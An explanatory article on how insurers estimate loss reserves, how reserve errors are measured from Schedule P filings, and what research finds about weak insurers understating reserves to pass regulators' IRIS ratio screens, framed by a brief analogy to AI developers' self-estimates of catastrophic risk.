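# How insurers bias their loss reserves, and what that suggests about AI developers' estimates of their own catastrophic risk

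## What is a loss reserve, and where does judgment enter it?

A loss reserve is an insurer's estimate, shown as a liability on its balance sheet, of what it will still pay on events that have already happened. The insurer makes the estimate itself, and the figure affects its reported profit, its taxes and its standing with regulators. Any organisation that estimates harm it may have to answer for is in a similar position, whether it is a mining company estimating the cost of cleaning up a site or an AI developer judging how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. A high figure can be bad for the developer too, since it can mean a delayed release or costly safeguards. Insurers' estimates are easier to check because most claims eventually come in and insurers pay them, so outsiders can compare the estimate with the result. Researchers have done this for over fifty years.

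### From accident to payment

Most of the evidence concerns property-casualty insurers, the American term for companies that insure cars, homes and businesses and cover their customers' legal liability. Life insurers also hold reserves, but Eastman suggests in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors* (2017) that they have less discretion because mortality tables are accurate.

A property-casualty policy usually covers events that happen while it is in force, but the claim may arrive much later, and the payment later still. Suppose a customer slips in a shop in December 2024, a lawyer writes to the shop's insurer in 2026, and the two sides settle in 2029. The insurer collected its premium for 2024 and had to close that year's accounts without knowing about the claim. Such delays are routine in liability insurance. Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024), in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*,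 give asbestosis, which can take years to produce a claim, as the extreme case, and add that even ordinary car and home insurance can involve waits of years.

Accounting rules require the insurer to carry a liability until it has resolved every claim. The liability covers all events up to the date of the accounts, reported or not, and includes the cost of investigating and settling the claims.

One part of a loss reserve consists of case reserves, the amounts set aside for individual known claims. A claims adjuster sets a case reserve from the facts in the file, or the insurer applies a formula to a whole class of small claims. The other part is IBNR, short for "incurred but not reported". Despite its name, IBNR also covers growth in claims the insurer already knows about, as Huggins Actuarial's *Understanding IBNR* explains. For example, an injury may turn out worse than the first medical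 report suggested. An older professional text, the *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Loss and Loss Adjustment Expense*, instead groups growth in known claims with the known claims. It splits the reserve into five elements and notes that actuaries disagree about which of them count as IBNR.

Because insurers collect premiums first and pay claims over many years, unpaid claims from several years of business accumulate on their balance sheets. Eastman puts the reserve at 40 to 50% of an insurer's liabilities, depending on the period. Weiss and her co-authors give an average of 56% for 2011 to 2014, including settlement costs. The reserve is usually the largest liability, but not always. For example, the largest liability of companies that mainly sell long car warranties is premium they have collected but not yet earned.

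An insurer's surplus is its assets minus its liabilities, and it protects policyholders if claims cost more than expected. The US industry ended 2025 with loss reserves of $1.03 trillion and a surplus of $1.27 trillion, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a review by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate. Even a 5% change in the reserves comes to about $52 billion, three-quarters of the $68.7 billion that the industry earned from underwriting that year.

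### The chain ladder

The standard way to estimate unpaid claims is the chain ladder, which projects them from how earlier years' claims grew. The table below shows an invented insurer with three years of business. Each row is an accident year, meaning all claims from events in that year, whenever they are reported, and each figure is the total paid so far. The example assumes that the insurer pays nothing on an accident year's claims after that accident year's third year.

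| Accident year | Paid by end of 1st year | Paid by end of 2nd year | Paid by end of 3rd year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 165 | 198 |
| Year 2 | 150 | 210 | |
| Year 3 | 200 | | |

The blank cells are the future, and the actuary's job is to fill them in. Years 1 and 2 together grew from 250 to 375 between their first and second year-ends, a growth factor of 1.5. From the second year-end to the third there is only Year 1 to go by, and it grew from 165 to 198, a factor of 1.2. The actuary applies both factors to Year 3:

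$$200 \times 1.5 \times 1.2 = 360$$

The insurer has already paid 200 of that 360, so the reserve for Year 3 is 160. (Year 2 needs a further 42, which is 210 times 1.2, less the 210 already paid.)

Marais and Grove (2026), in *Supervising the Chain Ladder*, give the general formula. Written out term by term, it is

$$f_j = \frac{C_{1,j+1} + C_{2,j+1} + \dots + C_{I-j,\,j+1}}{C_{1,j} + C_{2,j} + \dots + C_{I-j,\,j}}$$

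where $C_{i,j}$ is the cumulative amount for accident year $i$ at age $j$, and $I$ is the number of accident years. In words, add up one column, add up the column before it over the same accident years, and divide. The result is a weighted average of the separate years' growth ratios, in which a year with more claims weighs more; hence the name "volume-weighted". Year 1 grew by a ratio of 1.65 and Year 2 by 1.40. Their plain average is 1.525, and the weighting pulls the answer down to 1.5 because Year 2 was the bigger year.

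In 1993 Mack justified the weighting statistically by showing that this average minimises the suitably weighted squared errors if the variance of next year's total is proportional to the amount already on the books. So an insurer could, in principle, run the formula and book the result.

Insurers seldom do. Say the actuary looks at Year 1's ratio of 1.65, decides that one freak lawsuit inflated it, and leaves it out. The factor becomes 1.4, which lowers the estimated final cost from 360 to 336 and the reserve from 160 to 136. The claims have not changed, but the insurer's liabilities are 24 lower, and its pre-tax profit and surplus are each 24 higher. If it collected 400 in premiums for Year 3 and spent 30 running the business, its profit before tax and investment income rises from 10 to 34.

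The gain lasts only until the insurer corrects the estimate. If the claims do cost 360, it must then recognise the missing 24 as an expense. A reserve that is too low therefore moves profit to an earlier year without adding to the total, while one that is too high moves profit to a later year.

The difference is entirely in IBNR, so the total can fall without a change to any claim file. If the adjusters' case reserves for Year 3 add up to 90, IBNR is 70 under the first factor and 46 under the second.

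### What actuaries change by hand

Dropping a ratio is one of several adjustments that Marais and Grove describe as standard practice. Actuaries also give recent years more weight when the business is changing. They smooth factors that jump about from one age to the next, on the view that the jumps are noise. Where the company's own data are thin, they pull the factors towards a benchmark, such as the industry-wide pattern for that type of insurance. If they know that the company has begun to settle claims faster or more slowly, they shift the whole pattern earlier or later.

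Actuaries also run the chain ladder twice, once on payments and once on "incurred" amounts (payments plus case reserves), and reconcile the results before the insurer books either. The incurred version adds the claims department's judgment to the actuary's. If the department starts setting more generous case reserves, incurred amounts rise even though no claim has become more expensive, and an actuary who misses the change will project too much growth.

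All these adjustments can be sensible, and an actuary who refused to make any would often do worse. Marais and Grove are concerned that the file records the final factors but not the objectives behind them, and that two actuaries who hold the same view of the data can still arrive at different factors. They propose replacing the hand edits with a few declared settings: how fast old data lose weight, how much weight the benchmark gets, and how smooth the factors must be. Choosing the settings would still take judgment, but a reviewer could see that judgment and challenge it.

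### What past data can test

Marais and Grove divide the adjustments into two kinds. An experience adjustment changes how the actuary interprets the past, for example by treating a ratio as a fluke or a series of jumps as noise. A prospective adjustment reflects a belief that the future will differ from the past, even if the actuary has interpreted the past correctly.

An actuary can test an experience adjustment against past data. The actuary hides the most recent calendar year's figures, fits the factors to the rest, and compares the forecast with the hidden figures, then repeats this for earlier years. In the invented example, hiding the latest figures leaves only Year 1's ratio of 1.65, which would have forecast 247.5 for Year 2, when the insurer paid 210. This is only weak support for dropping the 1.65, because it is a single comparison and Year 2 could just as well be the fluke. Marais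 and Grove concede that the test is unreliable when the history is short or the business changes faster than the data build up, and that the actuary then falls back on judgment.

A prospective adjustment cannot be tested this way, because the hidden figures are also from the past. Someone who expects courts to take longer to hear cases, starting next year, may be right, but old data cannot confirm it.

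Marais and Grove apply their method to the general liability business of one small insurer, Tennessee Farmers Mutual. The insurer had paid $36.1 million on the accident years they study, and its later payments are known. The reserves below are in thousands of dollars.

| Basis of the projection | Reserve | Compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Incurred data, unadjusted | 5,458 | 87% too high |
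| Incurred data, adjusted | 2,000 | 31% too low |
| Paid data, unadjusted | 4,291 | 47% too high |
| Paid data, adjusted | 2,884 | 1% too low |
| Paid data, adjusted, with settlement assumed to take four months longer | 4,538 | 56% too high |
| What the insurer went on to pay | 2,915 | |

Marais and Grove picked this set of claims by hand because it was noisy enough to demonstrate their technique, so the near-perfect fourth line doesn't prove that the method works. They call the closeness spurious. The spread is more informative, since one company's records produced reserves from 2,000 to 5,458 and an actuary could defend every one of them. The projected total costs are within about 9% of each other, but the insurer had already paid most of that total, so the same difference is a much larger share of what was left to pay.

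The fifth line shows a hypothetical prospective adjustment. The belief that claims would take four months longer to settle raised the reserve by 57%, and no one could have told from the insurer's history whether that belief was sound.

Insurers cannot set reserves from past claims alone, because they also have to predict future costs. Under the January 2026 draft instructions for the NAIC's *Schedule P*, the part of the annual filing that tracks later revisions to each year's estimate, insurers are expected to reserve the amounts they will ultimately pay, "including anticipated inflation". Liability insurers also face social inflation, the tendency of claims to grow faster than general prices as litigation spreads and juries award more, which is harder to predict than ordinary inflation. Their reserves therefore depend partly on a forecast about society, including whether juries will keep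 increasing their awards.

Recent results suggest how hard it is to forecast claims. Risk & Insurance's *Liability Insurers Face Unexpected Reserve Headwinds in Recent Years* (2026) reports, from S&P data, that in 2025 US insurers added $7.30 billion to their estimates for past claims in the main line of general liability business. Such increases have historically come from old accident years, as claims mature over decades. This time they were concentrated in the years since the pandemic, for which insurers have seen little of how claims develop and must rely on older patterns. Yet the industry lowered its past estimates across all lines by $20.0 billion in the same year, with much of the reduction coming from workers' compensation and private car insurance. Errors in both directions are normal, and a single insurer's error is weak evidence of anything beyond the difficulty of forecasting.

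An actuary who sincerely expects lower jury awards and one who wants a lower reserve can write the same justification. To distinguish bias from sincere judgment, researchers need data from many insurers over many years and some way of knowing who stood to gain.

### Who chooses the figure, and who acts on it

Claims staff, lawyers and underwriters all contribute to the actuary's estimate, which the actuary may give to management as a range instead of a single number. Management then decides what to book. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* uses the word "reserve" only for the amount in the financial statement and calls the actuary's figure an "unpaid claim estimate". The standard does not cover what the client does with that estimate.

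The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Overview for P/C Insurers' Audit Committees* (2020) describes the actuary's range as the set of estimates that the actuary considers appropriate to book, which is much smaller than the set of possible outcomes. The range typically leaves out sudden changes in the law, the courts or the economy. Asbestos claims, which came in long after the policies had expired, are the classic example of what it can miss.

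Management can choose any reserve within the actuary's range. If the invented insurer's actuary considers anything from 136 to 160 reasonable, booking the low end instead of the high end raises profit by 24 without contradicting the actuary. In the United States, an appointed actuary must also sign an opinion on whether the booked reserve is reasonable, but a figure at the edge of the range can meet that standard. The Academy's guide therefore suggests that directors ask how management's position within the range has shifted over time, and why.

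Several outside parties act on the figure that management picks.

- Solvency regulators look to the surplus for signs that an insurer may fail, and a lower reserve makes the surplus larger.
- Tax authorities allow insurers to deduct estimated losses before they pay them, so a higher reserve reduces the current year's tax.
- Price regulators approve premiums in some lines, such as workers' compensation and car liability, and an insurer can point to the poor results that a higher reserve produces when it asks for an increase.
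- Rating agencies grade an insurer's financial strength, which a low reserve flatters.
- Investors value the company partly on its earnings, and a higher reserve depresses those for the year.

An insurer close to failure thus has reason to record a low reserve, and a profitable one with a large tax bill has reason to record a high one.

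## How can a reserve be shown to have been wrong?

An insurer may have an incentive to misstate a reserve without doing so. To test a reserve, an outsider needs the original estimate and a record of how it turned out. US property-casualty insurers file both every year in Schedule P, which covers up to ten year-ends.

### Reading Schedule P

In Part 2 of Schedule P, each row is an accident year and each column is a year-end at which the insurer estimated what that accident year would cost in total. The figures are incurred losses, meaning what the insurer has paid so far plus its reserve for the rest. They include IBNR, unlike the incurred data that actuaries use in the chain ladder. A row shows how the insurer revised its estimate for one accident year, while a column shows its estimates for all the accident years on one date.

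The table below gives part of Nationwide Mutual's 2011 filing, which Weiss and colleagues use as their worked example. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the top row pools all accident years before 2002.

| Accident year | End of 2006 | End of 2007 | End of 2008 | End of 2009 | End of 2010 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 3,587.1 | 3,623.6 | 3,685.8 | 3,714.6 | 3,739.1 | 3,746.4 |
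| 2002 | 5,956.8 | 5,944.9 | 5,938.3 | 5,932.8 | 5,924.5 | 5,933.3 |
| 2003 | 6,115.4 | 6,101.2 | 6,097.5 | 6,090.3 | 6,090.5 | 6,085.8 |
| 2004 | 6,339.4 | 6,341.6 | 6,309.3 | 6,284.5 | 6,269.8 | 6,263.2 |
| 2005 | 6,791.5 | 6,794.5 | 6,798.9 | 6,770.8 | 6,758.4 | 6,745.7 |
| 2006 | 7,073.9 | 7,017.1 | 7,020.0 | 6,984.0 | 6,944.2 | 6,919.3 |
| Total | 35,864.1 | 35,822.8 | 35,849.8 | 35,777.0 | 35,726.6 | 35,693.6 |

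The usual reserve error is the total at the end of year $t$ minus the insurer's estimate of the same losses five years later. Most researchers then divide by the insurer's assets:

$$\text{Reserve error}_t = \frac{\text{Incurred losses}_t - \text{Incurred losses}_{t+5}}{\text{Assets}_t}$$

Both terms cover only accident year $t$ and earlier years. At the end of 2006, Nationwide estimated these losses at $35,864.100 million. By the end of 2011, its estimate of the same losses had fallen to $35,693.628 million. The error before dividing by assets is therefore $170.472 million, and a positive error means that Nationwide had over-reserved.

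The formula uses incurred losses, but it measures the error in the reserve, because whatever Nationwide had paid by the end of 2006 appears in both totals and cancels out. The result is the reserve at that date minus both what Nationwide paid on those claims over the next five years and what it still held in reserve for them at the end of 2011.

Dividing the reserve error by the insurer's assets makes insurers of different sizes comparable. Eastman reports that earlier studies reached broadly the same results with other measures of size. Brown's *Variability of Loss Reserves*, a study of 169 Canadian insurers, instead compares the reserve with the later estimate of the same reserve. This shows how badly the insurer forecast its unpaid claims, while dividing by assets shows how much the error mattered to its finances.

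### Two errors for the same insurer

The $170.472 million is a calendar-year error, because it covers every claim on the books at one year-end. An accident-year error covers only one row, the claims from a single accident year. Nationwide first estimated its claims for accident year 2006 at $7,073.917 million and five years later at $6,919.259 million, so it over-reserved that year's claims by $154.658 million.

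The two figures are close only because errors offset each other. After 2006, Nationwide's estimates for 2002 to 2005 fell by a combined $175.1 million, but its estimate for the years before 2002 rose by $159.3 million because it had reserved too little for those oldest claims.

The two measures can even differ on the direction of the error. An earlier part of the same filing shows that Nationwide had under-reserved by $310.3 million at the end of 2002, judged five years later, but had over-reserved accident year 2002 by $27.4 million. A researcher would therefore class Nationwide as an under-reserver in 2002 using the first measure and as an over-reserver using the second.

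Barth and Eckles (2018), in *Anatomy of an Error*, trace both measures through five decades of research and argue that they serve different purposes. The calendar-year error suits questions about solvency, because an insurer's surplus on a given date depends on its whole reserve. The accident-year error is better for judging how well the insurer estimated the cost of new business. They also warn that some peer-reviewed articles contain a material mistake about how to define and measure reserve errors.

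Neither measure gives the effect on one year's profit, which depends on how the error changed during the year. Judged by the 2011 estimates, Nationwide's reserve was $362.2 million too high at the end of 2005 and $170.5 million too high at the end of 2006. The excess shrank by $191.7 million during 2006, which made that year's reported pre-tax profit too high by the same amount, even though the reserve was still too high at the end of the year.

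### What to compare the estimate with, and when

The 2011 column is partly an estimate, because some claims from 2006 and earlier were still open and the figure includes Nationwide's own reserve for them. Brown's Canadian data have the same problem, and he puts "true" in quotation marks when he describes the five-year figure. He accepts the figure because most claims have closed by then and the remaining reserve is small.

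Researchers have compared insurers' original estimates with two benchmarks. Weiss's 1985 study of car liability insurers used the claims that the insurer had paid five years later. *Empirical Evidence for Alternative Loss Development Horizons* (Schneider, Feldhaus and Kazenski, 1992) used the insurer's revised estimate, as the formula above does.

Suppose an insurer first estimates its losses at 100. Five years later it has paid 85 and realistically expects to pay another 18. The insurer seems to have over-reserved, because its first estimate is 15 more than it has paid so far. But the revised estimate of its total losses is 103, so it under-reserved slightly, by 3.

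The payment benchmark keeps the insurer's later judgment out of the result, but it treats every open claim as though it will cost nothing. That matters little for car insurance, because insurers settled 97 to 100% of car liability claims within five years, according to a 1980 finding by Smith that Weiss and colleagues cite. In lines where claims stay open for decades, it makes almost any insurer look over-reserved.

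The revised estimate includes the open claims but depends on the insurer to value them honestly. If the managers in the example record only 10 for the remaining claims instead of 18, the measured error becomes plus 5, and an insurer that under-reserved appears to have been cautious. Researchers who use this benchmark will therefore miss some of the bias at insurers that keep their reserves low for years.

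The measured error also depends on how long a researcher waits. Nationwide's calendar-year error for 2006 was $14.3 million after two years, so a researcher who stopped then would have called the reserve almost exact. The error had been $41.3 million after one year, and it grew to $87.1 million after three, $137.5 million after four and $170.5 million after five.

In *It's About Time*, Barth, Eastman and Eckles (2019) asked whether five years is the right period for judging a reserve. They used 20 years of data for every licensed US property-casualty insurer, according to Conlin (2021), a health insurance actuary. They found that for most lines, it may take longer than the ten years covered by Schedule P to establish the final cost. But they suggest that a fairly short period may be better for detecting deliberate manipulation.

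The longer a researcher waits, the more the error reflects court rulings, inflation and other events that nobody could have foreseen when the insurer set the reserve. A shorter wait leaves more of the final cost unknown but reduces this noise. It also loses fewer insurers to failure or merger, after which there is no later estimate to compare. Those lost include some of the weak insurers whose reserves researchers most want to examine.

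Barth and colleagues also examined the common practice of adding all lines of business together. An insurer can set aside too much for car claims and too little for liability claims, and the combined figure will look accurate.

### Honest estimates also miss

Reserve error is the amount by which one estimate missed, while bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction. An unbiased insurer can make large errors every year, as long as they average about zero over time. Bias need not be deliberate, since a flawed method can also produce estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

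Brown separates several sources of error. Random error arises when accidents are more frequent or more expensive than the insurer expected. Model error arises when a method's assumptions are false, as when the chain ladder assumes stable growth ratios but the ratios change. Parameter error arises when the actuary must estimate those ratios from only a few years of data. Deliberate error includes smoothing profits from year to year and holding extra reserves as a hidden cushion, a practice some insurers have defended as prudent.

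*What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (Van Oirbeek, 2026) gives one measure of how large errors can get when no manager has influenced the forecast. It uses 452 US portfolios from a public database of Schedule P filings, covering accident years 1988 to 1997. Each portfolio is one insurer's business in one of six lines. Van Oirbeek applied the chain ladder to the payments known at the end of 1997 and compared each forecast with what the insurer went on to pay.

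The median portfolio paid out 0.70 times its chain-ladder reserve, and 78% of portfolios paid out less than their reserve. For the middle 80% of portfolios, payments ranged from 0.09 to 1.26 times the reserve. Excluding one failed fit, total payments were 0.85 times total reserves, which suggests that the reserves were more accurate for larger portfolios.

Van Oirbeek also tested the ranges that actuaries put around such forecasts. Ranges produced by a standard method, the bootstrap, should have contained 95% of outcomes but contained about half. Payments fell below the range in 44% of cases and above it in 5%. When Van Oirbeek ran the same method on simulated data that matched its assumptions, the ranges contained 91.5% of outcomes, so the method failed on real claims mainly because they departed from those assumptions.

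These are Van Oirbeek's own forecasts, not the reserves the insurers booked. The sample also exaggerates the problem somewhat. A quarter of the portfolios had almost no payment data, and the selection rule admitted only portfolios with forecasts above $100,000, which favours forecasts that came out too high. But among the 303 better-documented portfolios, 28% of outcomes still fell below the range and only 6% above it. Van Oirbeek thinks changes in the number and size of claims during the late 1990s may explain the pattern. A simulated fall in claims produced similar errors, though he does not claim to have established the cause.

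The formula's forecasts were thus too high in more than three-quarters of cases, although neither taxes nor regulation influenced them. If insurers had booked these figures, an outsider might have concluded that they were inflating their reserves to save tax.

Insurers can also share an error in the other direction, by estimating losses too low. *Ignorance of Crowds* (2022) examines three lines of business, including workers' compensation, for accident years 1997 to 2001. The industry's first estimates, measured as a share of premiums, were 17%, 27% and 24% below the revised estimates nine years later. The combined shortfall exceeded $30 billion.

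*Ignorance of Crowds* attributes the shortfall to methods that react slowly to change, notably the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which relies heavily on an expected cost set in advance. Actuaries have a good reason to use it, because the chain ladder method overreacts to random swings in a single company's claims. Still, the size of the shortfall doesn't rule out a motive, since insurers that share an incentive could also all set their reserves too low at the same time.

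### Why researchers study many insurers at once

Reserve errors are noisy, but accounting researchers prefer them to the usual measure of manipulation, which is based on accruals, the part of reported profit that does not correspond to cash received or paid in the year. Researchers predict a company's accruals from facts such as its sales growth and treat the unexplained remainder, the regression residual, as a sign of manipulation. The residual also includes the effects of whatever the model left out, and there is no later figure that researchers can use to separate these from manipulation.

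According to Eastman, McNichols argued in 2000 that such models can be unreliable and that researchers should study specific large accruals instead. Loss reserves are large enough to qualify, and later filings show how each estimate changed. Another advantage, according to Weiss and colleagues, is that insurers are all in much the same business. Private companies and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, also file Schedule P, so researchers can study insurers that aren't listed on a stock exchange.

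Schedule P shows the reserve error but not whether it was deliberate, so Eastman goes too far in calling the error a direct measure of managerial bias. Weiss and colleagues make the same claim, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the figure mixes deliberate and innocent errors, and that separating them is difficult.

Researchers try to get around this by asking whether the errors follow the insurers' incentives. In simplified form, they estimate

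$$\text{Error}_{i,t} = \alpha_t + \beta \times \text{Incentive}_{i,t} + \gamma \times \text{Controls}_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

for insurer $i$ in year $t$. The term $\alpha_t$ absorbs errors that all insurers made in the same year, such as a shared failure to foresee inflation. The controls cover differences such as size and lines of business, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is whatever remains. The coefficient of interest is $\beta$. If the incentive is financial weakness, a negative $\beta$ means that weak insurers under-reserve more than otherwise similar strong ones.

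Large samples help because unrelated errors average out. Say ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 30% of the reserve, and one group of insurers sets its reserves 5% too low on purpose. Nobody could detect 5% in a single insurer's results. With 400 insurers in that group and 400 in a comparison group, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$30 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{400}} \approx 2.1$$

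percentage points, and a gap of 5 would stand out. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that one insurer's error tells nothing about another's. Insurers that write the same kind of business can all suffer from the same court ruling, so real samples contain less information than their size suggests.

Brown studied the reserves that his 169 insurers held from 1975 to 1986. They were on average about 1% too high, although those of 1982 were 9.3% too low. The year accounted for 6.0% of the variation in these errors, the insurer's size for 3.6%, and which company held the reserve for another 29.8%. The company effect suggests lasting differences between insurers, but an insurer's successive reserves also contain many of the same claims, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. His data did not explain 59.5% of the variation.

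Errors can also be linked to incentives without manipulation. An insurer may be financially weak because it suffered a run of unexpectedly expensive claims, and the same claims would make its earlier reserves look too low. Incentives also overlap, which is why Grace and Leverty tested several of them together in 2012.

The incentive to misstate a reserve is hard to measure when it depends on profit, because the reserve helps determine the profit. If an insurer under-reserves to turn a poor year into a good one, its accounts will show the good year and hide the motive. Weiss and colleagues therefore follow earlier studies in using what they call unbiased income, which is reported profit with the reserve error removed.

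But this correction can make honest insurers look as if they are smoothing their profits. Suppose two honest insurers each report a profit of 34. One is unlucky, and its old claims cost 24 more than it expected. The other is lucky, and its old claims cost 24 less. Ignoring tax, their unbiased incomes are 10 and 58, and their reserve errors are minus 24 and plus 24. The insurer with the poor year appears to have under-reserved and the one with the good year to have over-reserved. This happens by luck alone, because the reserve error is also used to calculate unbiased income. Evidence of bias is more convincing when the incentive comes from something that the later cost of claims cannot affect, such as a change in the law.

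Even a convincing result describes an average and doesn't show what any one insurer did. In Eastman's worked example, ACE American had over-reserved by $1.344 billion at the end of 2006, about 7% of its estimated incurred losses, compared with 0.5% at Nationwide. To learn whether that was caution, tax planning or an honest mistake, an outsider would need internal records, such as the actuaries' range of estimates and management's reasons for choosing a figure within it.

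## Do weak insurers understate reserves to pass regulators' tests?

The extra surplus from under-reserving is especially useful to a troubled insurer if regulators use a known rule to decide which companies to investigate. US regulators have had such a rule for decades, and much of the research on weak insurers is about whether managers set reserves to avoid triggering it.

### How the IRIS screen works

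State regulators can't read every insurer's accounts closely each spring, so the NAIC calculates financial ratios from the annual filings to help them decide which companies to examine first. *The Insurance Regulatory Information System Needs Improvement* (1990), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, dates the first version of this system to 1972. The NAIC renamed it the Insurance Regulatory Information System, or IRIS, in 1979. It had 11 ratios when GAO reviewed it and later 12, and the NAIC's *Insurance Regulatory Information System (IRIS) Ratios Manual* (2024) lists 13.

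At the time of GAO's review, a team of examiners read the accounts of any company with four or more ratios outside their usual ranges, and could refer the company to state regulators.

One ratio divides the insurer's premiums, minus what it pays reinsurers, by its surplus. A high ratio means the insurer has little surplus for the amount of business it writes, and the 2024 manual treats 300% or more as unusual. Suppose an insurer has net premiums of 70 and would have a surplus of 20 if it reserved honestly. Its ratio would then be 350%. If it instead understates its reserve by 5, its surplus rises to 25 and its ratio falls to 280%, within the usual range.

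The same cut also improves other ratios. Say this invented insurer has liabilities of 95, including a loss reserve of 60, and liquid assets of 92. Its agents owe it 9 in premiums, and its surplus a year ago was 24. The limits below come from the 2024 manual, and the example ignores tax.

| Ratio | Unusual at | With a reserve of 60 | With a reserve of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net premiums to surplus | 300% or more | 350% | 280% |
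| Change in surplus over the year | a fall of 10% or more | −17% | +4% |
| Liabilities to liquid assets | 100% or more | 103% | 98% |
| Premiums owed by agents to surplus | 40% or more | 45% | 36% |

The insurer goes from four breaches to none by cutting its reserve by 8%. An actuary's range of reasonable estimates can easily be wider than that. Eastman reports that under-reserving improves eight of the 12 ratios, worsens one and leaves three unchanged. The ratio it worsens is probably the estimated reserve deficiency, which compares the reported reserve with one based on the insurer's past experience.

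IRIS includes some protection against under-reserving. Two of its ratios measure how much the insurer has since raised its estimates of old claims. If the invented insurer restores the missing 5 a year later, the correction equals 20% of its reported surplus of 25, which is the level at which the one-year ratio counts as unusual. But the insurer can avoid reaching that level by keeping the estimate low for another year. The manual also treats a 50% rise in surplus as unusual, because a number of insurers reported dramatic increases before becoming insolvent.

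All the ratios depend on figures the insurer supplies. NAIC concedes that the tool cannot identify a misstatement, and GAO found that seven of the 11 ratios then in use relied on reported surplus.

A small change in surplus can alter the number of breaches at a real insurer too. NAIC's *IRIS Ratios* (2025) marks four of New Home Warranty Insurance Company's 13 values for 2024 as unusual. Two of the four measure the change in surplus, and they showed falls of 12% and 13% against a limit of 10%. If the company's surplus had been a few per cent higher, it would have had two breaches instead of four. The company reported all four, and an unusual value does not by itself mean that an insurer is in trouble.

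### What a fourth breach costs an insurer

GAO's description suggests that four breaches had milder consequences than the regulatory intervention researchers often say they trigger. In the 1987 round, examiners reviewed 950 of the 2,529 insurers that filed accounts. They marked 569 for more attention from state regulators and gave 234 of those the highest priority. The NAIC asked each top-priority insurer to file quarterly accounts and its home state to explain what the state planned to do.

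Home regulators often learned little from the IRIS results. Officials in all seven insurance departments that GAO visited said they generally knew the condition of their own insurers before the results arrived, and two departments did not use the results at all. An insurer therefore could not expect to deceive its home regulator just by keeping its count below four. The examiners could also select an insurer with a low count, because they used other criteria too, some of them secret.

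Regulators in other states relied on IRIS more than an insurer's home regulator did, and some found it useful in deciding which out-of-state insurers to license. In early 1990 the NAIC also published the usual ranges, so customers and competitors could count an insurer's breaches. An insurer that sold policies in many states therefore had good reason to stay below four breaches, even if its home regulator already knew about its problems.

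### Under-reserving close to the limit

Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, controlled for outside economic conditions and found that insurers whose true financial position was weak set lower reserves relative to their later claims than other insurers did. Insurers close to receiving regulatory attention understated their reserves by even more.

As Eastman explains, Petroni counted insurers as near the limit if they would have breached a fourth ratio without under-reserving. She also found that weak insurers under-reserved when she measured weakness without the IRIS ratios. Her results therefore show that weak insurers generally tended to under-reserve, and that those near a fourth breach tended to do so even more.

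In *Do insurers manipulate loss reserves to mask solvency problems?*, Gaver and Paterson (2004) identified the insurers in their sample that would have breached four or more ratios with unmanipulated reserves. Almost two-thirds of these insurers reported fewer than four breaches. Gaver and Paterson conclude that insurers manage their reserves to stay below the limit, and that this can delay regulators, sometimes for a long time.

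Delay can make an insurer's failure more expensive. An insurer that is short of cash can sell more policies and use the premiums to pay old claims. NAIC describes this as a very short-term solution that quickly increases the risk of insolvency. When an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay many of its policyholders' claims and charge the cost to other insurers. GAO reported that four liquidations since 1981 had each cost other insurers more than $100 million. Even when insurers reported honestly, IRIS could take 15 to 18 months to bring a new problem to regulators' attention.

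The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret, however, because researchers use the eventual cost of claims to work out how many ratios an insurer "would have" breached, so bad luck can look like manipulation. Suppose the invented insurer honestly expects its claims to cost 55 and reports a surplus of 25, but an unexpected court ruling raises the cost to 60. In hindsight its surplus was only 20, and it seems to have hidden four breaches.

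Luck alone could produce a large share of such cases. Imagine 100 honest insurers that all report three breaches and are close to a fourth. Half of them have bad luck with their claims, and in hindsight those 50 should have reported four. Another 50 insurers are so weak that they report four breaches whatever happens. A researcher would count 100 insurers that should have reported four breaches and find that half of them reported fewer, although no insurer had manipulated its reserves.

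These numbers are invented, and they don't show that luck explains two-thirds. To judge how much it explains, a researcher would also need to count the insurers that reported four breaches but, in hindsight, should have reported three. Honest errors should push insurers close to the limit across it in both directions. Petroni's comparison is less exposed to this problem where it uses a measure of weakness separate from the ratios, but classifying insurers as "close" to a fourth breach, as she does, also requires estimating what an unbiased reserve would have been.

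### Weakness without the screen

Grace and Leverty (2012) questioned whether earlier researchers had identified the right motive. In *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, they tested the known incentives together, under each of two definitions of reserve error from earlier research. They found that many earlier conclusions depended on which definition the researcher used and which incentives the analysis left out.

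Their main objection to the IRIS studies is that an insurer with four unusual ratios is usually in poor financial health, so it may have reasons besides the regulator's tests to look stronger than it is. If it lowers its reserve to reassure customers, eight of the 12 ratios will improve as a side effect, according to Eastman's account of their argument. A researcher who sees it go from four unusual ratios to three might wrongly conclude that the manager was trying to avoid the regulator.

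Grace and Leverty therefore included a predicted probability of insolvency, which estimates how likely each insurer is to fail. A version of the earlier regression shows the logic:

$$\text{Error}_{i,t} = \alpha_t + \beta_1 \times \text{Near fourth breach}_{i,t} + \beta_2 \times \text{Probability of insolvency}_{i,t} + \gamma \times \text{Other incentives}_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

If managers under-reserve to avoid the screen, $\beta_1$ should be negative even among insurers that are equally likely to fail. If they under-reserve because their insurers are weak, $\beta_2$ should be negative, and the fourth breach should make little further difference to reserves.

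Like Petroni, Grace and Leverty found strong evidence that financially weak insurers under-reserve more than others. But they concluded that their results cast doubt on the explanation, given by Petroni and by Gaver and Paterson, that insurers do so to avoid solvency monitoring.

A weak insurer has plenty of other reasons to make its finances look stronger than they are. Businesses may refuse to buy policies from an insurer that could fail before it pays their claims, and lenders and reinsurers may demand tougher terms. The owners have limited liability, so once their investment is nearly worthless, they have little more to lose by keeping the company open and hoping that claims turn out to be low.

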